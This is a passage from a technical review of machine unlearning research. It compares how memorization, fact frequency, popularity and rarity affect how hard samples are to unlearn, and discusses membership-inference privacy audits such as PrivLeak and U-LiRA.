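Most methods do worse as memorization rises. The low-memorization set needs no unlearning. The retrained model classifies 99.7% of it correctly, so it closely resembles the set that the two-level search identified as worst-case. Two papers from the same year gave opposite labels to much the same kind of image because the worst-case label depends on what the model still knows, while the easy label depends on how far the model is from a retrained one.

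Contrary to the general trend, the relabelling methods do best on highly memorized images on CIFAR-10. NegGrad+ beats SalUn on the low-memorization set and loses to it on the high-memorization set, and the 95% confidence intervals do not overlap in either case. This change in ranking did not carry over to CIFAR-100, where NegGrad+ leads on all three sets and SalUn, like the other methods, gets worse as memorization increases.

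Tang and Khanna (2025), in *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning*, split ImageNet, a much larger image collection, by memorization in the same way. With standard training, SalUn was the best of three methods on the low set (95.0%, against 88.5% for the NegGrad variant used there) and the worst on the high set (45.0% against 78.8%). This ranking change is the opposite of the one on CIFAR-10. Part of it may come from the score, which uses signed differences and so rewards a method for forgetting more than the retrained model does. SalUn's fault on CIFAR-10 was that it overforgot low-memorization images in this way.

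Entanglement had a similar but weaker effect. On CIFAR-10, from the low-entanglement to the high-entanglement set, fine-tuning's score fell from 0.95 to 0.91, SalUn's from 0.78 to 0.62 and random relabelling's from 0.77 to 0.44. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a wrong label on one image spreads to its neighbours in the retain set. Their detailed results don't support this for SalUn. On the high-entanglement set, SalUn kept 99.97% accuracy on the retain set but forgot too much, getting only 41% of the forget set right compared with the retrained model's 77%.

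There are two more reasons to be careful with the entanglement result. Average memorization rose with entanglement, from 0.08 in the low set to 0.13 and 0.39 in the others, so memorization may account for some of the effect. The score is also a poor way to compare sets built differently. The low-memorization set had an entanglement score of 21,134, about thirteen times that of the "high" entanglement set, yet most methods handled it easily. Any forget set whose centre lies near the overall centre will get a high score, wherever its individual members are. Tang and Khanna object to the same reliance on averages.

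In language models, NPO's poor results on strongly memorized TOFU samples fit the general trend, but they come from one method, so they don't test whether the ranking of methods changes. Memorization also means something different for a model that produces text instead of labels. Zhao and colleagues make this point about Barbulescu and Triantafillou (2024), who unlearn only the most memorized samples in a language model's forget set.

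### Splitting a mixed forget set

If different methods suit different samples, a mixed forget set might need more than one method. Zhao and colleagues' Refined-Unlearning Meta-algorithm (RUM) applies this idea. It divides the forget set into groups of samples that the model memorized to a similar degree, then unlearns the groups one after another, choosing a method for each. It treats groups it has not yet unlearned as part of the retain set.

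The test used 3,000 images, with 1,000 each from the bottom, middle and top of the memorization range. On CIFAR-10, fine-tuning scored 0.85 when applied to the whole set and 0.94 when applied group by group. Dividing the images into three random groups lowered the score to 0.71, so the gain came from grouping images by memorization. The best version scored 0.97 by leaving the low group alone, using fine-tuning for the middle group and using SalUn for the high group. On CIFAR-100, NegGrad+ was the best choice for every group, and grouping raised its score from 0.86 to 0.92.

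These gains may be larger than a user would see, because the forget set consisted of extremes, while most training images have low memorization. The experimenters also adjusted the settings at each step to match the accuracy of a retrained model, which someone who needs approximate unlearning would not have.

Memorization scores also take a lot of compute, because they require training many models with and without each sample. Zhao and colleagues instead averaged the model's confidence in the correct label over all training epochs. This average ranks CIFAR-10 images in roughly the reverse order of memorization (a rank correlation of −0.80) using 0.018% of the compute, and RUM worked about as well with it as with memorization scores. But calculating it requires a record of the whole training run, which users of a released language model rarely have.

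### One image at a time

A set of 3,000 images still averages over its members. Rizwan, Sarvmaili and colleagues (2025), in *Instance-Level Difficulty*, unlearned single images from classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and two collections of digits. They combined two quantities into a score of how well each attempt went: the drop in the model's confidence on the image, and the preservation of its performance on test images. They then checked six factors against this score. Four of them tracked difficulty:

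- the loss of performance on other data by the time the model changes its answer on the image;
- the distance that the weights move;
- the number of unlearning steps;
- whether a membership inference attack still recognizes the image as training data.

All four are known only after the unlearning run. The two factors that could be computed in advance were the image's distance from the model's decision boundary and its similarity to the rest of the training data, and neither showed a clear relation to difficulty. MRD and CUD are attempts to predict difficulty in advance for language models.

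The evidence for the four factors is uneven. For gradient ascent, NegGrad+ and SCRUB, test accuracy after unlearning had a rank correlation of 0.91 to 1.00 with the success score, but test performance is part of that score, which explains some of the correlation. The number of epochs is a more independent check, and its correlations were between −0.36 and −0.85. Under SalUn, the correlations for epochs were inconsistent, at 0.44, 0.11 and −0.20 on the three datasets. Rizwan and colleagues conclude that the factors do not depend on the unlearning method, but SalUn's results contradict this.

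The result for the gradient-based methods does fit Feng and colleagues' finding that the order of difficulty in language models was roughly the same across methods.

The lack of a link with similarity seems to conflict with the finding that entangled sets are harder, but the two studies measured different things. Rizwan and colleagues did not compare with a retrained model, so a typical image that any model would classify correctly counts as a failure to forget if the model's confidence in it stays high. Forgetting one image may also affect similar images far less than forgetting 3,000 at once.

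### What a deliberate choice can prove

If an experimenter changes only which samples are in the forget set, and keeps the model, set size and method the same, a large and repeatable change in the score must come from the choice of samples. This does not by itself show which property of the samples is responsible, because properties can overlap, as entanglement and memorization do.

Worst-case testing also cannot show how often such sets occur. In the tests with a random 1% of CIFAR-10, the retrained model misclassified 5.85% of the forget set. If errors are independent, the chance that it would classify every image correctly in a random set of that size (about 500 images) is less than one in a hundred billion. The images in a worst-case set are fairly ordinary, and Fan and colleagues could extend the set to 34% of the training data before the retrained model made a mistake. But a random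 forget set would almost never consist only of such images.

This is the basis for the objection that worst-case sets are artificial. Zhao and colleagues themselves expect real forget sets to mix common samples with rare, highly memorized ones. If so, the extreme scores exaggerate the differences a company would see when handling ordinary deletion requests, and a method that fails only on a set nobody would request may still be a good choice.

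The privacy counterargument is that a promise to delete data has to hold for every person who asks, however rare the hard cases are. Good average performance doesn't help someone whose data the model still reveals, and Rizwan and colleagues point out that right-to-be-forgotten laws often require the removal of specific individual records.

The reply is convincing for highly memorized samples, which can include rare personal data. It is much weaker for the sets that the two-level search finds. A model's correct answer on those images is little evidence that it trained on them, since a model that never saw them gives the same answer. A privacy test should therefore target the samples on which the unlearned and retrained models differ most, rather than the samples the unlearned model still gets right.

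The best method for protecting everyone can also differ from the best method on average. Across the three CIFAR-10 memorization sets, NegGrad+ has a slightly higher mean score than SalUn (0.82 against 0.81) but a lower minimum (0.66 against 0.76).

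## Experiments that control how often a fact or text was seen in training

Computing memorization scores for a large language model is infeasible, but counting how often the training data mention a fact is easier. Many documents name Paris as the capital of France, while a private person's phone number may appear in only one. Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025), in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, suspected that repetition strengthens a model's "belief" in a fact and so makes the fact harder to unlearn. They tested this on invented people, whose frequency in the training data they controlled, and on real facts, whose frequency they could only count.

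### Invented people with ten times the exposure

The first experiment used 10,000 invented people, each with a random birthday, birth city, university, major, employer and employer's city. Templates turned these details into a six-sentence biography and six questions with answers. Half of the people formed the retain group, and the rest formed three equal groups, one high-count, one low-count and one for measuring utility. The high-count people had ten times as many biographies as the others.

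Krishnan and colleagues trained GPT-2 models of 20, 50, 124 and 210 million parameters from scratch on everyone's biographies, but only on the retain group's questions. The models therefore had to learn question answering from that group and apply it to people who appeared only in the biographies. By the end of training, they completed biographies with about 99% accuracy and answered questions about the other three groups with about 80%. The high-count group reached that level sooner, but the groups finished close together, so a gap between them after unlearning cannot simply reflect an earlier one.

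The team then made the models forget one attribute at a time, using only the questions about that attribute. They tried gradient ascent, SimNPO and refusal training, which trains the model to answer "I don't know". All three had a retain term, so the gradient ascent here is a form of GradDiff. They scored the models with ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the reference answer's wording appears, in order, in the model's output.

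The clearest figures are for employers in the 20M model under gradient ascent. Question answering fell below 20% for both the low-count and high-count groups, along similar curves, but biography completion fell about 20 points further for the low-count group. The paper reports the same pattern for other attributes and model sizes, and for SimNPO, but the 20-point figure is only for this case.

So the two groups were about equally hard on the questions used for unlearning. They differed only when the model had to state the same fact in another form. A benchmark such as TOFU, which tests a model on the questions it has just unlearned, could miss such a difference.

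Because the attributes were random, a model not trained on a person's biography could name the employer only by chance. The knowledge left after unlearning is therefore also a fair measure of distance from the retrained model, which is rarely true for real facts.

Refusal training was the exception, with biography completion never falling below 98% for either group. The models had not seen "I don't know" before unlearning, and Krishnan and colleagues think they simply memorized it as the response to these questions. If a method leaves a fact in place, the fact's frequency can hardly affect how well the method removes it. The methods therefore responded differently to frequency, but the paper reports no change in their ranking.

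After gradient ascent, larger models failed the questions as thoroughly as smaller ones but could still complete more of the biographies. Unlearning seems to have blocked one way of retrieving the fact while leaving much of the fact in the model.

The groups differed in variety of wording as well as repetition. Each extra biography of a high-count person used newly drawn templates, so the model was trained on that person's facts in many wordings but on a low-count person's facts in only one. The completion test also used new templates, which may have favoured people whose training biographies were more varied. Separating the effects of repetition and wording would require a third group whose biographies repeat word for word. It is unclear whether varied wording makes unlearning harder or easier. It may give a model more ways to retrieve a fact, but some fine-tuning experiments suggest that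 learning from paraphrases makes later unlearning more efficient.

"Low-count" is also relative, because the models trained for 100 epochs and even a low-count biography appeared at least 100 times. The experiment provides little evidence about facts that appear only once in training.

### Real facts in OLMo-7B

To repeat the test on real facts, Krishnan and colleagues used OLMo-7B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, because its pretraining corpus, Dolma, is public and searchable. They collected questions about capitals, about who wrote particular books, and about a mixture of Wikipedia facts from the ZSRE dataset. For each fact, they counted how often the subject and the answer occur within 200 tokens of each other in Dolma. They sorted the facts into three buckets by this count, unlearned 100 facts from the high or the low bucket, and used the middle bucket as the retain set.

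| Facts | Median count, low bucket | Median count, high bucket | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | 4,897 | 1,749,344 | 357 |
| ZSRE | 226 | 185,913 | 823 |
| Books | 124 | 21,362 | 172 |

Two tests checked the result. One asked a paraphrased question and scored the model's answer. The other gave the model ten worked examples, then a question with its correct answer, and compared the probabilities of "True" and "False" as the next word. For a similar loss of utility, the model usually kept giving more of the high-count answers than of the low-count ones. Even where it stopped giving the high-count answers, its true/false score for those facts stayed at 99% or higher. Scores for low-count facts fell further on both tests.

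The gap between the tests is consistent with what the unlearning loss targets. Gradient ascent and SimNPO lower the probability of producing "Paris" after a question about France. In the true/false test, "Paris" is already in the prompt, and the model only has to choose between "true" and "false", which the loss never targeted.

The true/false test has weaknesses. It shows the model only correct answers from the forget set, so a model that leans towards "True" scores well whatever it knows. One of the ten worked examples in the prompt is also mislabelled, with "No" marked as a false answer to whether sharks are mammals. And a model that accepts any familiar pair of names would produce the observed pattern, since high-count pairs are the ones it has seen together most often. The paraphrase test doesn't have these problems and shows an effect in the same direction, so the evidence that frequency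 matters doesn't depend on the true/false scores, but the claim that unlearning barely affects famous facts does.

### What else separates famous facts from obscure ones

The OLMo experiment sorts facts by exposure but does not assign it, so anything that goes along with fame could be the real cause.

The counts are only a rough measure of how often OLMo saw a fact. *Othello* is among the low-count books, with a count of 128, because the question uses the play's full title, *The Tragedy of Othello, The Moor of Venice*. OLMo has certainly read about Othello more often than that. Other counts are too high. The count of over seven million for brewing and beer includes every passage that mentions both, whether or not it says that one produces the other. "High" and "low" also mean different things in different datasets. Aruba and its capital, Oranjestad, occur together 44,341 times and are in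 the low bucket for capitals, yet the median for high-count books is about half that. If the absolute count decided difficulty, Oranjestad should be harder to forget than the author of a typical high-count book, but the paper does not compare them.

Some famous facts are easy to guess. The high-count ZSRE questions ask which continent Canada, Libya and Mozambique are in, and there are so few continents that a model could lose the fact and still answer correctly. The capitals are a better test in this respect because every question has the same form.

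Famous facts also have more connections to other facts. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) traced what happens to related Wikipedia facts when fine-tuning changes one of them. Among facts the model already knew, those with more connections were more likely to be corrupted by updates elsewhere, and updating them spread errors more widely. These experiments replaced facts rather than unlearning them, but both procedures change shared weights. If unlearning works similarly, a popular fact could be hard to remove without damage because of its connections, even if the model had read it no more often than an obscure one. The result also complicates the idea that popular knowledge is firmly fixed, since updates elsewhere disturbed popular facts most.

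Frequency is also different from verbatim memorization. A model can know a fact from thousands of differently worded passages without being able to recite any of them, or it can recite a licence text that it has seen many times. Bărbulescu and Triantafillou (2024) studied verbatim memorization. They argued that an unlearning method should treat each passage according to how strongly the model has memorized it, and they built an attack showing that leading methods that ignored this failed to protect privacy. They also proposed two methods, one based on gradient ascent and the other on task arithmetic, which adds and subtracts whole sets of weight changes. Their position is the language-model counterpart of grouping images by memorization before unlearning them.

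The findings on frequency seem to conflict with those on images, where rare and odd examples were the hard ones, mostly because the two differ in what the model has to forget. A typical image needs little unlearning because a model retrained without it still recognizes it. Krishnan and colleagues instead wanted the model to forget the fact itself, however many documents support it. If someone asked a developer to delete one travel article that mentions Paris, the retrained model would still know the capital of France, so the original model wouldn't need to forget it. The result from Krishnan and colleagues is about removing knowledge, so it doesn't show that a document full of common facts is hard to unlearn.

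### Popular and rare facts in UNLamb

Later work estimated exposure from Wikipedia instead of counting words in a corpus. In *The Silence of the Facts*, Borisiuk, Savchenko and colleagues (2026) built the UNLamb benchmark from PopQA, an existing set of questions about Wikidata facts. They ranked 11,600 facts by the monthly page views of their subjects. In the 10% setting, one forget set contains the 1,160 least popular facts, the other contains the 1,160 most popular, and the middle 80% is the retain set. The two forget sets are the same size, but the selection does not match them by question type or answer length.

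The team fine-tuned Llama models on all the facts before unlearning. Both fine-tuning and unlearning used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. The table gives ROUGE-L scores for the 8-billion-parameter model. Lower is better on the forget sets and higher is better on the retain set.

| Method | Rare forget set | Retain set afterward | Popular forget set | Retain set afterward |
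|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.969 | 0.989 | 1.000 | 0.989 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.633 | 0.867 | 0.191 | 0.409 |
| GradDiff | 0.852 | 0.978 | 0.998 | 0.990 |
| NPO | 0.763 | 0.936 | 0.411 | 0.831 |
| RMU | 0.726 | 0.622 | 0.882 | 0.596 |

Borisiuk and colleagues conclude that popular facts are harder to unlearn. If difficulty is measured by leftover knowledge, the table shows the opposite for gradient ascent and NPO, which removed far more of the popular set than of the rare one. If it is measured by collateral damage, popular facts do look harder, especially under gradient ascent. But every run used the same learning rate, which under these two methods evidently affected the popular set more, so the model lost more of both the targeted facts and its other knowledge. A fair comparison would measure collateral damage at equal levels of forgetting.

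The runs on 15% of the facts come closest to that. Gradient ascent at a third of the usual learning rate brought the popular set down to 0.499 and left the retain set at 0.842. The nearest result for rare facts came from GradDiff at the full rate, which brought the rare set down to 0.454 and left the retain set at 0.728. This is weak evidence because the methods differ, but it hardly suggests that unlearning popular facts does more damage to the retain set. The paper also says that popular facts need more aggressive settings for the same amount of forgetting. Its tests at three learning rates support this for RMU, but gradient ascent and NPO removed more of the popular set than of the rare set at every rate.

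Gemma 7B, the other model in the study, showed the opposite pattern. Gradient ascent cut its score on rare facts from 0.46 to 0.25, but on popular facts only from 0.91 to 0.85. Unlearning the rare facts also lowered the retain score from 0.50 to 0.40, while unlearning the popular facts left it unchanged. In both models, gradient ascent did more damage in the run that caused more forgetting.

UNLamb also confounds a fact's popularity with when the model learned it. Before fine-tuning, the 8B Llama model scored 0.536 on the most popular 15% of facts and 0.051 on the least popular, so it learned almost all of the rare facts during fine-tuning but already knew many of the popular ones from pretraining. The smaller Llama models don't help separate the two, because they scored only 0.160 and 0.211 on the rare set even after fine-tuning, which left little to forget.

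Some methods rank differently on the rare and popular sets. RMU removes slightly more than NPO from the rare set and much less from the popular set, and gradient ascent preserves the retain set better than RMU in one case and worse in the other. These results come from one seed. The paper also recommends methods by popularity. With a 10% forget set, it recommends gradient ascent for rare facts and NPO for popular ones. With a 15% forget set, it recommends GradDiff for rare facts and gradient ascent for popular ones. Gradient ascent therefore switches from rare facts to popular ones when the forget set grows by half, and the 15% recommendation also compares runs at different learning rates. The switch looks more like an effect of tuning than a stable match between method and kind of fact.

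General benchmarks showed little of this damage. Gradient ascent on the popular set cut the 8B model's retain score by more than half but lowered its MMLU accuracy only from 67.0% to 65.9%. Krishnan and colleagues saw something similar in OLMo, where answers to open questions got worse but scores on small versions of two multiple-choice tests did not. A study that measures utility only with MMLU could therefore miss most of the extra damage from a difficult forget set.

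### The same facts, with and without fine-tuning

A second benchmark from the same group varies a fact's popularity separately from whether the model was fine-tuned on it before unlearning. Borisiuk, Savchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Unlearning*, collected 28,600 Wikidata facts for DUET, which an earlier version of the paper called DUAL. They scored popularity by Wikipedia link counts and kept only facts that Llama-3.1-8B could already recall, so pretraining had taught the model both the rare and the popular ones. They unlearned facts directly from one copy of the model, and fine-tuned a second copy on all the facts before unlearning. The main tests used questions about cities, with 482 facts in each forget set.

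With the pretrained model, the two forgetting scores moved in opposite directions on popular facts. ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with the reference answer, rose from 0.766 to about 0.92 after unlearning, and Borisiuk and colleagues read this as the model relearning what it should forget. But a second language model, used to judge factual accuracy, scored the answers lower after unlearning than before. It had given the original answers 0.915, well above their ROUGE-L score, so many of them were probably correct but worded differently from the reference. Unlearning may have made the answers shorter or more uniform while making some of them wrong. The judge is also imperfect, since it gave the fine-tuned model only 0.773 on rare facts even though those answers matched the reference almost word for word.

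The judge's accuracy scores on the forget sets, all at one learning rate, show how popularity and origin interact:

| Model and facts | Before | Gradient ascent | GradDiff | NPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, rare | 0.584 | 0.368 | 0.358 | 0.349 |
| Pretrained, popular | 0.915 | 0.804 | 0.817 | 0.793 |
| Fine-tuned, rare | 0.773 | 0.507 | 0.572 | 0.521 |
| Fine-tuned, popular | 0.862 | 0.261 | 0.254 | 0.276 |

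In the pretrained model, accuracy fell about twice as far on rare facts as on popular ones, which agrees with the OLMo results. In the fine-tuned model, it fell more than twice as far on popular facts as on rare ones. The facts, methods and learning rate were the same, so which kind of fact was harder to unlearn depended on whether the model had already been trained on the questions.

For rare facts, the pretrained and fine-tuned models can be compared at nearly equal forgetting. NPO lowered accuracy on these facts by 0.24 in the pretrained model and 0.25 in the fine-tuned one, while accuracy on the retain set fell by 0.09 and 0.03, respectively. The difference in retain-set losses was larger under gradient ascent, at 0.17 for the pretrained model and 0.02 for the fine-tuned one. Fine-tuning on the rare facts first therefore reduced the damage that unlearning them did to the retain set. Popular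 facts don't allow this comparison, because the fine-tuned model forgot so much more of them. It also lost more accuracy on the retain set, so the paper's general claim that fine-tuned models preserve more knowledge doesn't hold for popular facts.

The fine-tuned result also varies across models and methods. In fine-tuned Gemma 7B, GradDiff and NPO left the ROUGE-L score for popular facts above 0.96 but cut the score for rare facts to about 0.3. UNDIAL, which trains the model on an adjusted version of its own predictions, also removed more of the rare facts from a fine-tuned model. The result depends on the fine-tuning method too. After NPO, the score for popular facts was 0.997 when fine-tuning had updated all of Llama's weights, but 0.364 when it had updated only LoRA's added matrices. In the pretrained Llama model, popular facts were harder to unlearn with all three gradient-based methods.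 After fine-tuning, popularity had no consistent effect.

DUET's fine-tuned model had already been trained on the facts in pretraining, so it does not show what happens with entirely new ones. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) comes closer, in models that take both images and text. It pairs real faces with synthetic identities, and real landmarks with fictitious ones, and teaches the model the invented half of each pair by fine-tuning. During unlearning, in both LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B, performance on the invented material dropped sharply within the first epoch, while performance on the real material declined much more slowly. The paper's explanation is that invented facts are fairly isolated and less entangled with the rest of what the model knows. But the invented facts are also the last thing the model learned, so recency could also explain the difference, and the comparison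 can't separate the two explanations.

### What exposure explains, and what invented facts leave out

Only the GPT-2 experiment assigned exposure to facts at random, and even there wording varied along with repetition. Facts about people with ten times as many biographies survived unlearning better, which supports the claim that samples differ in difficulty. The OLMo and pretrained DUET results agree, but the famous and obscure facts they compare also differ in other ways. Together, the three sets of results also make a level shift likely when a forget set of pretrained knowledge moves from obscure facts to famous ones. They don't establish a ranking change. The best candidates for one are UNLamb's results, which come from a single seed.

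Rare facts are not necessarily safe once a model has unlearned them. Privacy audits find that rare personal data leak more. This is consistent with rare facts being easy to suppress on average, because a suppressed fact may still leave a detectable trace.

For TOFU, whether a fact was learned in pretraining or fine-tuning matters more than how popular it is, because the model learns all of TOFU's facts in fine-tuning, from the same questions that it later unlearns. The image-and-text experiments suggest that such facts disappear unusually fast, and the DUET results on rare facts suggest that removing them does unusually little damage. A method that performs well on TOFU may therefore struggle to unlearn facts about a real person that appeared in many pretraining documents and wordings.

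TOFU probably understates how much difficulty varies, as well as the average difficulty. Its fictitious authors all get equal exposure, so the benchmark has no gap as large as the one between *Twilight*, which occurs near its author's name 209,420 times in Dolma, and a novel that occurs near its author's name 114 times. Two methods could respond very differently to that gap and still score alike on TOFU.

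No simple correction would turn a TOFU score into an estimate for pretrained knowledge. In DUET, fine-tuning made popular facts much easier to suppress but also led to more damage on the retain set at the same learning rate, so the direction of the error depends on whether the score measures forgetting or retention. Some uses need no correction, because a company that fine-tunes a model on customer records and later has to delete some of them faces almost exactly the task that TOFU imitates.

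## Privacy audits of rare and individual samples

Privacy audits look for signs that a model was trained on a particular text, whether or not it still outputs the information in it. Rare samples leak the most in these audits, which seems to contradict the frequency experiments.

### What a membership attack measures

Membership inference attacks, like the one in MUSE, score each text by how likely the model is to have trained on it. The simplest version uses the model's loss, which is usually lower on training text. Another divides the loss by the text's compressed size, so that repetitive text does not look like training text just because it is easy to predict. A third, Min-K%, uses only the text's least likely tokens.

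To test an attack, an auditor runs it on the forget set and on similar texts that the model never saw. The usual summary is the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that the attack scores a random text from the forget set higher than a random unseen one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect detection.

For MUSE, Lee and colleagues turned this into a forgetting score called PrivLeak:

$$\text{PrivLeak} = \frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{unlearned}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}$$

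Zero means the attack does as well on the unlearned model as on the retrained one. *Underestimated Privacy Risks for Minority Populations in Large Language Model Unlearning* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the formula with the AUC as defined above, so a positive value means the model has not fully forgotten. A negative value means over-forgetting, where the forget set is less likely under the unlearned model than under one never trained on it. This is also a leak, because an attacker can look for text with a suspiciously high loss. MUSE scores the attack in the opposite direction, which reverses the signs. The figures below use Wei and colleagues' sign convention.

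Over-forgetting can be severe. On MUSE News, a model unlearned using NPO with a retain term reproduced almost nothing from the forgotten articles. But it assigned them such low probability that the attack could separate them from unseen articles with an AUC of about 0.97 (calculated from the PrivLeak score).

The formula includes the retrained model because an AUC of 0.5 is not always the right target. In *Deletion You Can Check*, Gulati and Wunder (2026) fine-tuned small Llama and Qwen models, then repeated the fine-tuning without the forget set. On abstracts of scientific papers, the retrained models had an AUC of about 0.47. On books, the AUC was 0.122 for the retrained Llama model and 0.257 for the retrained Qwen model. The comparison books came from a different population than the forget set. When Gulati and Wunder replaced them with unused books from the same pool as the forget set,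 Qwen's AUC rose to 0.523.

A score near zero is also not enough, because a badly damaged model can get one. Gulati and Wunder tried gradient ascent at seven strengths, alternating it with training on the retain set. At four of those strengths, the average AUC was close to chance, but the model's perplexity on retained text (a measure of how poorly it predicts the text) had risen at least twelvefold.

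### Rare area codes in the Enron emails

Wei and colleagues suspected that randomly drawn forget sets hide the risk to people with unusual data. Their main test used the Enron corpus, about 536,000 emails from employees of the bankrupt energy company. Many contain phone numbers, whose area codes are very unevenly distributed. Houston's 713 occurs 135,307 times and Allentown's 484 occurs once. The team built three forget sets of equal size:

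- **Random** contains randomly chosen emails with phone numbers.
- **Canary** contains the same emails, but with every area code changed to 484.
- **Minority** contains real emails with the rarest area codes.

"Minority" here means any value that is rare in the data, whether or not it has to do with a social group.

The team fine-tuned GPT-2 on 10,000 short extracts and Llama-2 7B on 50,000, and used 1% of the training data as the forget set. Each unlearning method could use compute equal to at most ten passes over the forget set, and stopped early if the model's perplexity on the training data rose by more than one point. Gradient ascent reached the perplexity limit after its first pass on both models, so the methods used different amounts of compute.

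The table gives PrivLeak for GPT-2 under the loss attack. The last three columns, calculated from the paper's figures, show how much of the initial leakage each method removed.

| Method | Random | Canary | Minority | Removed, Random | Removed, Canary | Removed, Minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.190 | 0.283 | 0.340 | – | – | – |
| Random labels | 0.118 | 0.191 | 0.210 | 38% | 33% | 38% |
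| EUk | 0.027 | 0.080 | 0.124 | 86% | 72% | 64% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.089 | 0.140 | 0.127 | 53% | 51% | 63% |
| NegGrad+ | 0.183 | 0.271 | 0.327 | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| SCRUB | 0.167 | 0.251 | 0.321 | 12% | 11% | 6% |

The random-labels method trains the model to predict random tokens on the forget set. EUk resets the last few layers (three here) and retrains them on part of the retain set.

Wei and colleagues conclude that minority data leak at least 20% more in most cases. The 20% is relative to the Random set, so 0.12 against 0.10 would qualify. Their Enron phone results compare both Canary and Minority with Random across two models, seven methods and three attacks. By a count of those results, leakage after unlearning was at least 20% higher than for Random in 68 of 84 comparisons. Tests with rare email domains and with court cases from rare years gave broadly similar results, with more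 exceptions.

Testing NegGrad+ on GPT-2 would give a leakage of 0.183 with the Random set and 0.327 with the Minority set, which is good evidence of a level shift.

### How much of the leakage was there before unlearning

Most of the extra leakage from rare samples was present before unlearning, so it is not evidence that they resist unlearning. In the same experiments, Canary and Minority leaked at least 20% more than Random in all 12 comparisons before any unlearning. In the table, the Minority set initially leaked 79% more than the Random set. A method that halved every sample's leakage would leave 0.095 for Random and 0.170 for Minority, which is still a 79% gap. NegGrad+ reduced each set's leakage by about 4%, so the relative gap barely changed.

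After this correction, the results differ by method. Gradient ascent removed a larger share of the leakage from the Minority set than from the Random set (63% against 53%). EUk removed a smaller share from the Minority set (64% against 86%) but a larger absolute amount (0.216 against 0.163). SCRUB removed less from the Minority set by both measures, but the absolute difference is only 0.004.

Some of these differences may be noise. All the experiments used a single random seed. With 100 forgotten emails, the AUC has a standard error of about 0.03, which corresponds to an error of about 0.06 in PrivLeak if the retrained model's AUC is near 0.5. Much of that error cancels in comparisons of the same emails before and after unlearning, or with and without the changed area code, but less cancels between Random and Minority because they contain different emails.

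On Llama-2, the rare data's higher starting PrivLeak left it leaking less than the Random set after unlearning, but only because gradient ascent overshot on all three sets. The method lowered PrivLeak by similar amounts on each (0.62, 0.67 and 0.64). The Random set started lowest, at 0.060, so it overshot furthest and ended at −0.562, while the Canary set went from 0.242 to −0.430.

The best evidence that rare samples resist unlearning comes from the rare email domains. On GPT-2, gradient ascent lowered PrivLeak from 0.303 to −0.279 on the Random set but only from 1.145 to 0.739 on the Minority set. However, the Minority scores are inflated because PrivLeak divides by the retrained model's AUC, which was low on that set. If that AUC were 0.5, PrivLeak could not exceed 1, so a value of 1.145 means that the AUC was at most 0.47. The rare emails therefore differ from the test emails even under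 a model that trained on neither. The attack may also have been nearly perfect on the rare emails at the start, and near that ceiling the losses can change a lot before the AUC does.

The correction also changes how to read the results for Langevin unlearning, which Wei and colleagues recommend for its balance of privacy and utility. This method adds noise to the gradients during both the original training and unlearning. On the Enron phone data, the GPT-2 trained with noise leaked only 0.097 on the Random set and 0.170 on the Minority set before any unlearning. Unlearning lowered these to 0.092 and 0.157, reductions of 5% and 8%. Most of the benefit came from the noisy training, so a developer could not get it by applying the method to a model already trained without noise.

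Whether the leakage before unlearning should count toward a sample's difficulty depends on how difficulty is measured. A sample that starts with more leakage takes more work to bring down to a fixed level. The starting level is irrelevant if difficulty means how slowly leakage falls, and by that measure these results show no consistent effect of rarity. The person who asked for deletion cares only about the leakage that remains, so Wei and colleagues' proposal to report the worst of the three sets suits that person's needs. A test of the unlearning method should also report the leakage before unlearning.

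The Canary set changes only the area code, which rules out differences in the rest of the email and makes this the cleanest comparison in the paper. But every canary received the same code, 484, which the model saw almost nowhere else, so it could learn the code from the canaries as a group. The experiment shows that content found only in the forget set leaks more, which is slightly different from showing that a single rare email leaks more.

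### Attacks tailored to each sample

The attacks above apply one rule to every text. That is a weakness, because a loss that is normal for one text can be suspiciously low for another. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, built an attack called U-LiRA that has a separate rule for each sample:

1. Train many "shadow" models on different random subsets of the data.
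2. For a given sample, collect some models that trained on it and then unlearned it, and others that never saw it.
3. Record each model's confidence in the correct answer for that sample, and fit one bell curve to each group.
4. Check which curve better fits the confidence of the model under attack.

Most of the work used CIFAR-10 images. The team trained 256 models and ran unlearning on 40 forget sets for each model. Each forget set contained 200 images from one class. Against the two best unlearning methods, a standard attack was right less than 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. U-LiRA's advantage over guessing was two to three times as large. The unlearning methods ranked similarly under both attacks, so the weaker attack mainly underestimated the leakage.

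The effect of unlearning varied widely between images. For each of the 5,000 images in the class, Hayes and colleagues measured how unlearning changed the attack's estimated probability that the image had been in the training data. Most methods lowered this probability for a large share of the images, but every method raised it for some. Each image's result is an average over 100 models, so bad luck in a single run cannot explain the differences. Results for the same image still varied a lot between runs. One image had an average probability above 0.9, yet the attack missed it in 10 of 100 models that differed only in the order of their training data.

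Unlearning also made images that nobody had asked to remove more vulnerable to the attack. With NegGrad+, the attack became more successful on nearly 70% of the retained images, perhaps because the method trains on them again. A utility score based on accuracy would not reflect this added risk.

Hayes and colleagues repeated the test on Google's PaLM 2, a large language model. They fine-tuned it on 1,000 ordinary prompts and responses plus 300 artificial ones: 100 random strings, 100 invented private facts and 100 false answers. They then unlearned one type at a time. When they did this by further training on the retained data, no single stopping point suited all three types. The random strings were hardest to detect after two passes, but by the tenth pass the attack was as accurate on them as before unlearning. The private facts and false answers became gradually harder to detect, but the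 attack's accuracy on them never fell below 80%.

Hayes and colleagues tried the obvious remedy on the random strings, which is to stop unlearning each sample separately. They excluded a string from further updates once its probability had fallen to the level expected from a model not trained on it. The probabilities of many excluded strings kept falling because unlearning the remaining strings affected them too, and the attack was still more than 75% accurate. How far a sample is forgotten therefore depends partly on the rest of the forget set.

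### Mixing exposed and protected samples

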